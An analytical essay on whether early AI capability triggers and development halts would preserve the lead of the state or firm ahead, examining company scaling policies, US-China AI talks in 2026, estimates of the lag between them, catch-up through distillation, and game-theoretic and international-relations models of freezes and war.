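# Early AI Halt Triggers as a Way for Leading States and Firms to Keep Rivals Behind

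## Capability triggers and who is ahead in AI

A capability trigger is a stated level of AI ability at which developers must stop or hold back. Proposals for such triggers concern frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. If developers must stop, the result is a halt, during which they train nothing more capable until the parties agree to resume, though they may usually keep running existing systems. Governments could write a trigger into a treaty, and a company can write one into its own rules.

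One possible trigger is a system that can carry out AI research without people. To test for it, a developer would give the system a problem of the kind its own staff work on, such as cutting the cost of training the next model by a fifth. The system would have to form hypotheses, write the code, run the experiments and produce an improvement that holds up, all without human intervention. If it succeeded, everyone bound by the agreement would have to stop. The trigger targets this ability because recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, could increase capabilities faster than people can check them.

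That trigger is hard to define precisely. "Without people" could mean without people for a day or for a year, and "research" could mean tuning a known method or finding a new one. If the drafter chooses the weaker meaning of both terms, the best systems may reach the trigger soon. If the drafter chooses the stronger meanings, reaching it could take years. Whoever defines the terms therefore also roughly sets the date of the halt.

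A cap on computing power limits what goes into a system (the number of operations in a training run, or the number of chips in a data centre). An inspector can count chips and estimate the size of a run before it starts, whereas abilities can be tested only once a system at least partly exists. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, because better instructions and tools draw more out of the same model, and a developer that would rather not stop has a strong reason to try less hard. But unlike a trigger tied to the ability itself, a fixed cap becomes looser as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years the cap would permit a system that would have needed eight times as much computing power as the cap allowed when the parties signed.

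A cap and a trigger also affect different parties. A cap most constrains whoever has the most chips, while a trigger first affects the leader, meaning the state or firm with the most capable systems, however it got there. Some suspect that the leader may want an early trigger because a halt that stops everybody would keep it in front, even though being the first to reach the trigger is a reason to want it set high. An early trigger is one set at or near present abilities, well below the level at which most parties expect catastrophe. Fear of the technology could lead the leader to make the same proposal, and one government or chief executive can easily have both motives. How much of the lead survives depends on the form of the halt, especially whether those behind must stop where they are or may catch up first.

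### The thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI developers already set their own triggers. OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, calls its top level "Critical". Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches that level for self-improvement when it can do AI research fully automatically, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But reaching a Critical level need not mean a long stop. In September 2026 OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, in cyber capabilities. It had paused some internal work on the model in August, and it began a limited release within days of the announcement, reserving the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers.

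From October 2024, the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a rival American developer, called for stricter safeguards once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that month that, under the new terms, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so whether it pauses now depends partly on how far ahead it is.

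Such a threshold binds only the company that set it, and that company can revise or drop it on its own. No known international agreement in force by early December 2026 obliges any state or firm to halt when a system reaches a stated ability. The nearest thing is a set of essays and statements from September 2026 in which heads of American labs called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the rate of improvement without stopping it.

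### How far behind the followers are

A halt can only preserve a lead that exists, so the size of the lead matters. Its natural measure is the lag, the time a state or firm behind the leader needs to reach the leader's present level.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the frontier. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, found two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), American and Chinese models began trading places in performance rankings in early 2025, and the leading American model held a 2.7 percent advantage in the Arena ratings in March 2026.

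People quote all three figures as the size of the American lead, but only some of them measure it. Epoch AI's four months is the gap between open models and the frontier, so the followers include open American models but not closed Chinese ones. People read it as a national gap because many of the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, which makes it a fair proxy but not a direct measure. The UK institute tested only two Chinese models, in a single field, and the gap can vary by task. A model can be half a year behind the leader at breaking into computer systems and level with it at summarising a contract.

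Arena comes closer to measuring skill at tasks like summarising contracts. Its users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. A percentage gap between ratings is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. If the top rating is around 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which under the standard chess formula means the higher-rated model wins about 56 votes in 100. Users therefore notice little difference between the two countries' best models on the questions they ask. Both models can easily handle many of those questions, so the ratings hide whatever gap exists on the hardest work, which is where a capability trigger would be set.

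A model's lag behind the frontier, measured in time, is its gap in score divided by the rate at which the frontier's score rises. On an index where the frontier gains 12 points a year, a model 4 points behind is four months behind. If the frontier speeds up to 24 points a year, the same 4 points amount to two months. The lag can therefore shrink while the gap in points stays the same, so two honest analysts can describe the same race as stable or tightening, depending on whether they measure points or time.

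Another weakness of public comparisons is that they mostly cover models the public can use, so they understate the lead of a lab that keeps a finished model in-house for months. All three figures also predate the autumn's releases, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September.

Which country is ahead depends on what is being compared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" on chips, The Straits Times reported on 20 November in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending export limits and had an interest in the claim, but a Chinese analyst quoted by Global Times, Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in Beijing, also says the United States has the advantage in advanced chips, foundation models and capital. Chen lists China's strengths as its large market, industrial system and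 range of applications. China is also ahead on price. DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text) for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5.

A country can be months ahead in models and years ahead in chips. Followers can close a gap in models cheaply by distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model, but no comparable method works for chip factories. A halt called tomorrow would freeze the gap in models, which is probably between a few months and half a year for released systems. The gap in chips would determine how fast each side could move once development resumed.

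### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American officials have openly linked the US lead in AI to the talks with China. In May 2026 Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions with China on AI if China were leading. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* also reports his plan to put American best practices and values in place and then "roll those out to the world". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said more mildly that President Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more leeway to approve such discussions. Neither remark concerns a halt, but they show that Washington sees AI rules as something to negotiate while it is ahead.

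Global Times, citing China's Ministry of Commerce, reports that China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism at its eighth round. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published on 21 September, described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Three days later, while President Xi Jinping was in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

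The summit nevertheless produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents. Both sides confirmed these in statements that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) summarised, though the Chinese statement was one page long and had little detail. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

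Bessent described part of the American agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly about serious incidents. Testing before release comes closest to a trigger, since a trigger needs agreed tests, but exchanging practices leaves each side free to test as it likes and to continue whatever the results. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary listed neither testing before release nor human judgment among the subjects. By then neither government had announced who would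 staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account mentions no limit on development. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Euronews contrasted the two positions in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

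On 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Even with a text and inspectors, it would restrict only how armed forces use AI, and developers could go on building systems of any ability. Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. These could in principle include a capability trigger, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

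None of the steps between September and the end of November limits how capable a system either country may build, and Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In the United States, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development in response to an essay on superintelligence by Meta's chief AI officer, but this is one legislator's position and not an offer to Beijing.

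American policy on chips did change in those weeks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Bessent said after the meeting that American labs needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official weighing an American proposal for an early trigger would therefore have a recent example of Washington both discussing shared risks and tightening limits that bind only the side that is behind.

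## How the form of a halt decides who gains

A government considering a proposed trigger needs to know who would have to stop, because the same trigger can preserve, erase or reverse a lead. Suppose a laggard is six months behind a leader, which is close to the real gap between the best American and Chinese models. Epoch AI puts that gap at seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Suppose also that both sides gain one point a month on some index of capability, so that when the leader stands at 100 on 1 January, the laggard stands at 94.

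### Four forms of halt

A freeze in place stops every party where it is when the first one reaches the trigger. A common ceiling lets every party advance up to the trigger and no further. A grandfathered trigger binds those still below it and lets those already past it keep what they have. A halt can also bind only the leader, as when one country stops without any commitment from its rival. The trigger in the table is 100, except for the grandfathered trigger, which is 97 and falls between the two parties' levels.

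| Form of halt | Who stops | Leader and laggard after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | Nobody | 106 and 100 | 112 and 106 |
| Freeze in place | Both, in January | 100 and 94 | 100 and 94 |
| Common ceiling | Leader in January, laggard in July | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Grandfathered trigger | Laggard only, in April | 106 and 97 | 112 and 97 |
| Leader-only halt | Leader only, in January | 100 and 100 | 100 and 106 |

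A freeze in place keeps the laggard six months behind, but that gap can be measured in two ways. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a forward-looking gap, the time the laggard needs to reach today's frontier, from a backward-looking one, the time since the frontier was where the laggard is now. The two are equal while both sides move at the same steady speed. By the end of a two-year freeze, the forward-looking gap is still six months of work, but the backward-looking gap has grown to two and a half years, because the leader passed the laggard's level six months before the freeze began. Officials in the lagging country could then truthfully complain that its models were two and a half years out of date, even though the treaty had not added to the work of catching up.

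A common ceiling eventually removes the lead, wherever the ceiling is set. If it were 130 instead of 100, the leader would keep its six-month lead for another two and a half years, then lose it while waiting for the laggard to catch up. A lower ceiling therefore ends the leader's advantage sooner, although people usually suspect that early triggers protect it. A ceiling below 100 would require the leader to withdraw its best model or ask for an exemption, and the exemption would turn the ceiling into a grandfathered trigger.

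Choosing between a freeze and a ceiling is politically difficult. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman discusses Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese deal that would slow development while giving Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up. He thinks those are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment".

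Under the grandfathered trigger, the laggard gets three more months, reaches 97 in April and stays there while the leader keeps improving. By the end of the year the gap is 15 points and growing by a point a month. Raising the trigger to 100 would not help the laggard much, since the leader would be at 106 when the laggard got there. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar cut-off, since it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967. In a milder version, the leader could keep its system at 100 but build nothing better, and the gap would settle at three points. The phrase "keep what they have" could mean either version, so a drafter would have to specify whether it covers only the existing model or also the right to improve it.

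If only the leader stops, the laggard catches up in July and leads from then on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a slowdown rather than a halt, and he limits it for the same reason. If companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts Amodei's limit but thinks it leaves too little time. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

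### How followers catch up

Equal speed is a simplification, since followers may well be faster because they can copy. Under a common ceiling, the laggard's catch-up time is the gap divided by its own speed, so it would need four months instead of six at 1.5 points a month, and three months at two points a month.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways for a lab with little computing power to keep up. It can invent better methods than its richer rivals, copy their methods, or distil their models. Only inventing better methods can take it past the frontier, but copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

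To distil a model, the follower sends it many problems, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets the follower skip much of the reinforcement learning, or trial and error towards a set goal, that taught the stronger model to solve such problems. That saving has become more valuable. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In one experiment the article describes, a small model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek was trained on 800,000 examples from the lab's strongest model, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

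Distillation has limits. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 79.8 percent on a hard mathematics competition. Of the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from it, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but not ten, across a broad range of abilities, and calls its own evidence patchy. The benefits also vary by task. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls them "very jagged", with the largest gains where a lab has no full training process of its own. But the think tank CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese model has absorbed the gains, other Chinese developers can freely distil from it.

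ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, of how many months distillation saves Chinese labs. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, and on past trends that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about six and a half months. That estimate rests on a few experiments, so it could be well off. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, cited in Hindustan Times, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

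The laggard's speed comes from following the leader, so it may not last once the leader stops. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote Plan A, estimates that the raw American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because it would have no newer American models and algorithms to learn from. In the example, the laggard would slow to about half a point a month and would need a year instead of six months to erase the lead under the common ceiling.

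That estimate is a judgement with no published calculation behind it, but its direction is plausible. Distillation speeds a laggard's approach to a common ceiling more reliably than it helps the laggard overtake a leader that has stopped alone. Under a common ceiling, the laggard only has to reach a level where a model it can learn from already exists, provided the leader keeps its best model on the market. To overtake a leader that has stopped alone, it has to go beyond any model it could copy. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, told his staff in July that the firm would give up distillation for this reason. In a paraphrase by the Chinese technology blog LatePost, he said the technique would let the company keep closing the gap but make it difficult to truly surpass the frontier.

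A leader can also make itself harder to follow. ChinaTalk considers a case where American labs keep building but hold each new model back for six more months of safety tests. If learning from American models is worth about six months to Chinese labs, they lose about as much from the delay as they gain, and the balance between the best available models hardly changes. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that such defences, together with tighter rules on renting chips abroad, could widen the gap from between three and six months to about nine.

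### Whether an earlier freeze locks in more

On the index in the example, the date of a freeze makes no difference to its size, since the gap is six points in every month. But some measures of capability grow exponentially. Let the leader's capability at time t be e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, and let the laggard have what the leader had a time d earlier. The gap between them is then

e^(gt) − e^(g(t − d))
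= e^(gt)(1 − e^(−gd)).

If the growth rate and the lag stay constant, so does the part in brackets, while e^(gt) keeps growing. A later freeze therefore locks in a larger absolute gap, so an earlier freeze is not always better for the leader, even under the type of treaty that best preserves a lead.

Suppose capability means the length of the longest job a system can complete alone, and that this doubles every year. If the leader's system can manage a ten-hour job, a laggard six months behind can manage about seven hours, and a freeze that day locks in a gap of three hours. If the freeze comes three years later, the leader can manage 80 hours and the laggard about 57, so the gap is 23 hours. The laggard has 71 percent of the leader's capability in both cases. The later freeze therefore gives the leader no extra advantage if only the ratio matters, but a much larger one if the range of work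 that only its system can do is what counts.

The lag may not stay constant. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate of the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If capability doubles every year, the absolute gap can grow even as the lag shrinks. A six-month lag would have to fall below about 2.7 months within a year before waiting reduced the gap. A fall over a year from eight months to five and a half, the midpoints of the institute's two ranges, would still widen the gap by about half. The argument for freezing before the lead disappears is stronger if the leader cares about time, because each month by which the lag shrinks is a month of lead lost.

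### What keeps moving during a halt

Existing systems would usually keep running during a halt, and *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that businesses could keep finding new uses for them. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose building the separation between training and use into the hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only inference chips, which run finished models. Some would have an approved model's parameters built into their circuits. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more. Under a freeze in place, a ten-year pause would leave the laggard putting its weaker model into new chips the whole time.

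The number of chips matters even if the models are equal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, below the 16 to one that IFP gives for leading labs. If both countries had models of the same ability, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, which Parrack likens to having nine times as many AI workers across the economy and the armed forces. In a cyber conflict, it could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese attacker and still have more copies than China for everything else. A common ceiling on model ability would leave this advantage intact. Its practical value is less certain than its size, because the ninth copy may add much less than the second where the work depends on scarce factories or data.

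More chips would also let the leader advance faster once the halt ended. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If a common ceiling had brought the two level, the laggard might then gain one point a month and the leader 1.9. At those rates the leader would regain its six-point lead in under seven months. By that estimate, a common ceiling only suspends the American lead, unless China uses the halt to build up its chip supply.

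Stocks built up during a halt can also make the restart dangerous for everyone. AI Futures Project warns that a long international agreement would leave a great deal of compute unused for capability work, "dry tinder" for very rapid progress if the deal collapsed. Plan A therefore includes a mechanism for destroying compute, which the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. Even if a rule required companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, they could generate and store training data before it took effect, and their human engineers could keep making existing models more efficient. Both would probably favour the leader, which has a stronger model to generate data with and more chips that would benefit from any efficiency gain.

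Deployment is a less certain advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies and separates the gap in technology from the gaps in deployment and hardware. In the model, wider use produces experience that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. If these effects are strong enough, a modest early lead can compound into lasting dominance without any recursive self-improvement, but the follower catches up if ideas spread quickly or investment is slow to adjust. A common ceiling would block improvements to the AI models but leave the leader free to spend its income on hardware. The study assumes that AI works reliably and can fully replace human labour, which would be far from true under a freeze at present abilities. Its results are therefore better evidence that such a feedback loop could exist than that it would operate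 under an early trigger.

China might also deploy AI faster. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April, Chan described Chinese programmes for bringing AI into manufacturing, healthcare, research and government services, and long-standing efforts by the military and security agencies to use it. All of these would continue during a halt. If the two countries' models were equally capable and what remained was competition to use them in factories, China's larger industrial base could help it do better than its share of chips would suggest.

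A badly worded halt would miss the models that companies keep in-house, which ChinaTalk thinks add about two months to the American lead. In the example, a leader whose released model scores 100 could have an internal model that scores 102. If inspectors under a common ceiling tested only released models, the leader would appear level with its rivals while staying two points ahead. AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to see test results for internal models too.

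If one party to a freeze secretly keeps training, the freeze binds only the other. The researchers writing in Mint accept that nobody may be able to detect a small model training on a single computer, but they say that going significantly beyond the present frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, all disguised as ordinary use. The leader could hide such a project more easily because it has more chips. The laggard, however, would gain more from a small secret project under a freeze, because the methods that took the leader from 94 to 100 already exist and some of them are public. A violator's chips and methods also determine its breakout time, the time it would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one.

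A laggard could avoid even that work by stealing the leader's model. Parrack notes that American labs are not on course to secure themselves against a state, and that theft or distillation could hand over much or all of the lead overnight. A successful theft would wipe out the lead that a freeze in place had preserved. Under a common ceiling, the thief would save at most the six months it would otherwise have spent catching up.

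## When a leader gains from an early trigger

A leader that knows how a halt would treat its lead still has to decide whether it wants one, and that depends on what it expects if everybody carries on. Let v be the value the leader places on a lead, p the added chance of disaster from going on, and C the loss a disaster would bring. If the halt is a freeze in place and the leader expects it to hold, the leader should prefer to freeze now when

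v(lead now) > (1 − p) × v(expected later lead) − p × C.

The left side is what the leader keeps by stopping. The right side is what it can expect on average from continuing, given that it gets the later lead if all goes well and loses C if it does not.

### One proposal, two motives

In these illustrations, the present lead is worth 6 in arbitrary units. Suppose the leader expects its lead to be worth only 4 in a few years and sees no danger in going on, so p is zero. The right side is 4, and the leader prefers to freeze even though it has no safety concern. If it expects the lead to grow to 10 and still sees no danger, it races. But if it also sees a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 50, the right side becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and the leader freezes because it fears the disaster.

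The leader with the shrinking lead and the frightened leader would propose the same trigger and the same date. They would be equally keen on the proposal, since both compare 6 with 4.

Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest level of danger at which a leader prefers to freeze:

p = (v(later) − v(now)) / (v(later) + C).

For the leader whose lead would grow from 6 to 10, this is 4/60, or about 7 percent. If it put the harm from a disaster at 500 instead of 50, it would freeze at less than 1 percent. Two leaders can therefore agree on the odds and the state of the race but disagree about a trigger, because one thinks a disaster would be much worse. For a leader with a shrinking lead, the formula gives a negative number, so that leader would freeze even if there were no danger.

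All this assumes that the halt freezes each party where it is. If the halt instead sets a common ceiling, the laggard catches up and the left side falls towards zero. The leader with the shrinking lead would then refuse an early trigger, since even a lead worth 4 is better than none. The leader who fears disaster would also refuse, unless it put the chance of disaster above one in six.

Suppose the laggard loses exactly what the leader gains from a lead, and both would lose C in a disaster. The laggard then prefers a freeze in place when v(lead now) is less than (1 − p) × v(expected later lead) + p × C.

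| Illustration | Present lead | Later lead | Added danger | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking lead, no danger | 6 | 4 | 0 | Freezes | Refuses |
| Growing lead, no danger | 6 | 10 | 0 | Races | Would freeze |
| Growing lead, some danger | 6 | 10 | 0.1 | Freezes | Would freeze |

With no danger, a freeze only transfers value between the sides, so two rivals with the same forecast can never both want it. Danger makes agreement possible. In the last row, both sides would accept a freeze at any present lead worth between 4 and 14. Real rivals' interests are not completely opposed, since both gain from trade and new medicines, but the more opposed those interests are, the more an agreement depends on shared fear.

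The most awkward case is when the lead is shrinking and the leader fears disaster but the laggard does not. If the lead would fall to 4 and the leader sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster, going on is worth −1.4 to the leader, so it badly wants to stop. A laggard that sees no danger refuses, because it would be 6 behind if both stopped and only 4 behind if both went on. It would also have good reason to be suspicious, since it sees no explanation for the offer except the shrinking lead.

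### What the leader gives up

So far we have assumed that the leader cares only about its lead and about avoiding disaster. By halting, it would also lose the benefits of further progress that don't depend on its rivals, such as better medicines, higher productivity or more revenue. If those benefits were worth 3, the leader with the shrinking lead would compare 6 with 7 and carry on.

An early trigger would also hurt the leader, which is the main reason to be less suspicious of early triggers. The leader is nearest the trigger, and the model it cancels would have been the best in the world, with customers who could get nothing like it elsewhere. A self-interested leader therefore wants an early trigger only if it expects to lose more as its lead shrinks than it would gain from further progress. A government that cares mostly about military advantage may meet that condition sooner than a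 company that depends on selling better models each year.

An early halt would also save the leader the money it spends on staying ahead. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a related calculation that can lead to war, in which a state may prefer to fight if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once. A freeze that held would end much of this continuing expense without a war. The saving could be a large part of the appeal for a leader whose next model costs far more than the last and gives it only a few months of advantage.

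### Growing and shrinking leads

Given this inequality, and other things equal, we should expect leaders to favour freezes when they think their lead will shrink and resist them when they think it will grow. Recursive self-improvement would tend to widen a lead, while cheap imitation by rivals would tend to narrow it.

Suppose again that a leader is at 100, a laggard is at 94, and each gains a point a month. Suppose also that a system at 105 can do enough AI research to double its developer's speed. The leader reaches 105 in five months. The laggard reaches it six months later, when the leader is at 117. The laggard is still six months behind, but the gap has grown from six points to 12. If there is no such acceleration and the laggard gains 1.5 points a month by copying, the original six-point gap halves in six months and disappears in a year.

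The leader's gap can narrow and then widen in the same race. Suppose the laggard gains 1.5 points a month by copying, and research doubles in speed at 105 points. The gap narrows to 3.5 points by the time the leader reaches 105, then widens to 4.7 by the time the laggard gets there, a little over two months later. In that case, the leader would have done better to freeze at the start. But if research became ten times as fast at 105, the gap when the laggard arrived would be about 23 points, and the leader would have done better to race. The case for freezing can therefore depend on the size of the acceleration, which nobody can yet measure with confidence.

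China's lag on cyber tasks has been shrinking, but defences against distillation are improving, so an American leader could honestly expect its lead to narrow or grow. The US government's refusal to slow down fits the prediction for a leader that expects its lead to grow, but hostility to regulation would also explain it.

A trigger at 105 would stop the leader just as its lead was about to grow. A leader that was confident of reaching 105 first and saw no danger would want a higher trigger or none. Support for a halt at automated AI research is therefore harder to explain by self-interest than support for a halt at today's level, unless the leader expects its rival to arrive close behind or to steal the system.

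Third, the lead may hardly depend on the leader's speed. *America First*, an essay from the 2026 debate on pacing, starts from the claim that Chinese labs advance largely by distilling American models. If so, it argues, slowing American models alone might slow the whole field and preserve the American lead without a treaty. The essay presents this as speculation without much empirical grounding, and it credits Chinese labs with techniques that American labs have since adopted. A leader in that position would lose little by slowing down, but it would also have little reason to seek a binding trigger, because it could slow down and speed up again at will.

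### Expected decline as a cause of war

Political scientists have studied the same calculation in decisions to go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight, given that war is destructive and a settlement could leave both sides better off. Part of his answer concerns a state that is strong now but expects to weaken. Its rival would like to promise moderation in return for peace, but nothing will hold the rival to that promise once it is stronger. If the expected decline is large enough relative to the losses from fighting, the declining state does better to attack at once.

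Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger, even if it expects no attack. The argument holds even when both sides judge each other's motives correctly. In 1914 German leaders were willing to run a serious risk of war partly because they feared the further growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making.

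Powell gives the condition in a simple form. Suppose that fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake, and that the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, bargaining fails when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state attacks when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. The speed of the shift also matters, because a slow shift leaves time for a series of small concessions. War becomes a danger when power shifts within one round of bargaining by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting.

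A leader with a shrinking lead is a declining state, and a freeze would stop its decline without a war. But the rising laggard has to agree, and it normally has no reason to. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that in both Fearon's and Powell's models, rising states have an interest in keeping the peace so that their power can keep growing. By the same reasoning, a laggard that is catching up would want peace without a freeze. Monteiro and Debs also point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war anyway, so the models do not capture everything that drives a rising state.

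A rising state might accept limits in one circumstance, when doing so could save it from attack. Fearon notes that it can then gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. Under the old European practice of compensation, a state that had gained territory let its rivals make gains of their own. An AI laggard might accept a freeze for a similar reason if it otherwise expected much harsher chip controls or sabotage of its data centres. Its consent would probably last only as long as the threat of those measures.

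If the lead is growing, the laggard is the declining state, so it has the stronger motive both to seek a freeze and to attack if it cannot get one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops it. Recursive self-improvement would be the kind of large, rapid shift in power that Powell describes. He also analyzes cases where a small concession causes a jump in power, such as the loss of a mountain pass that protects the country behind it. Reaching the level at which AI takes over AI research could cause a similar jump, so a state might tolerate its rival's slow progress up to that level but not the next step.

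Whether a state wants a freeze depends on the balance of power it expects, which it can misjudge. Before the war of 1904, as Fearon recounts, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it thought itself far stronger, while the Japanese knew how good their own army was and had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region. Japan could not just announce its strength, because Russia had no reason to believe it and explaining its plans would have ruined them. AI developers create a similar problem when they keep their best models in-house. If both sides think they are pulling ahead, neither wants a freeze, but if both think they are falling behind, both may want one even without fearing the technology.

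### Fixing the rules while ahead

A leader can also try to preserve its position through rules. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) focuses on the settlements after great wars, when the victor has a sudden surplus of power. The victor can dominate other states, withdraw, or offer to restrain itself in exchange for institutions that lock in a favourable order. The third option gives up some gains now for an advantage that may outlast the victor's superiority. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods economic institutions. It tried to bind other states while staying as free as possible itself, but Ikenberry argues that the institutions inevitably limited American power to some extent too.

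He also asks why weaker states would agree. A leader that expects to decline is keen to settle early, but rivals who expect the same might do better to refuse and wait for better terms. In his account, they may sign anyway because they fear an unrestrained leader, most of all when the gap in power is widest.

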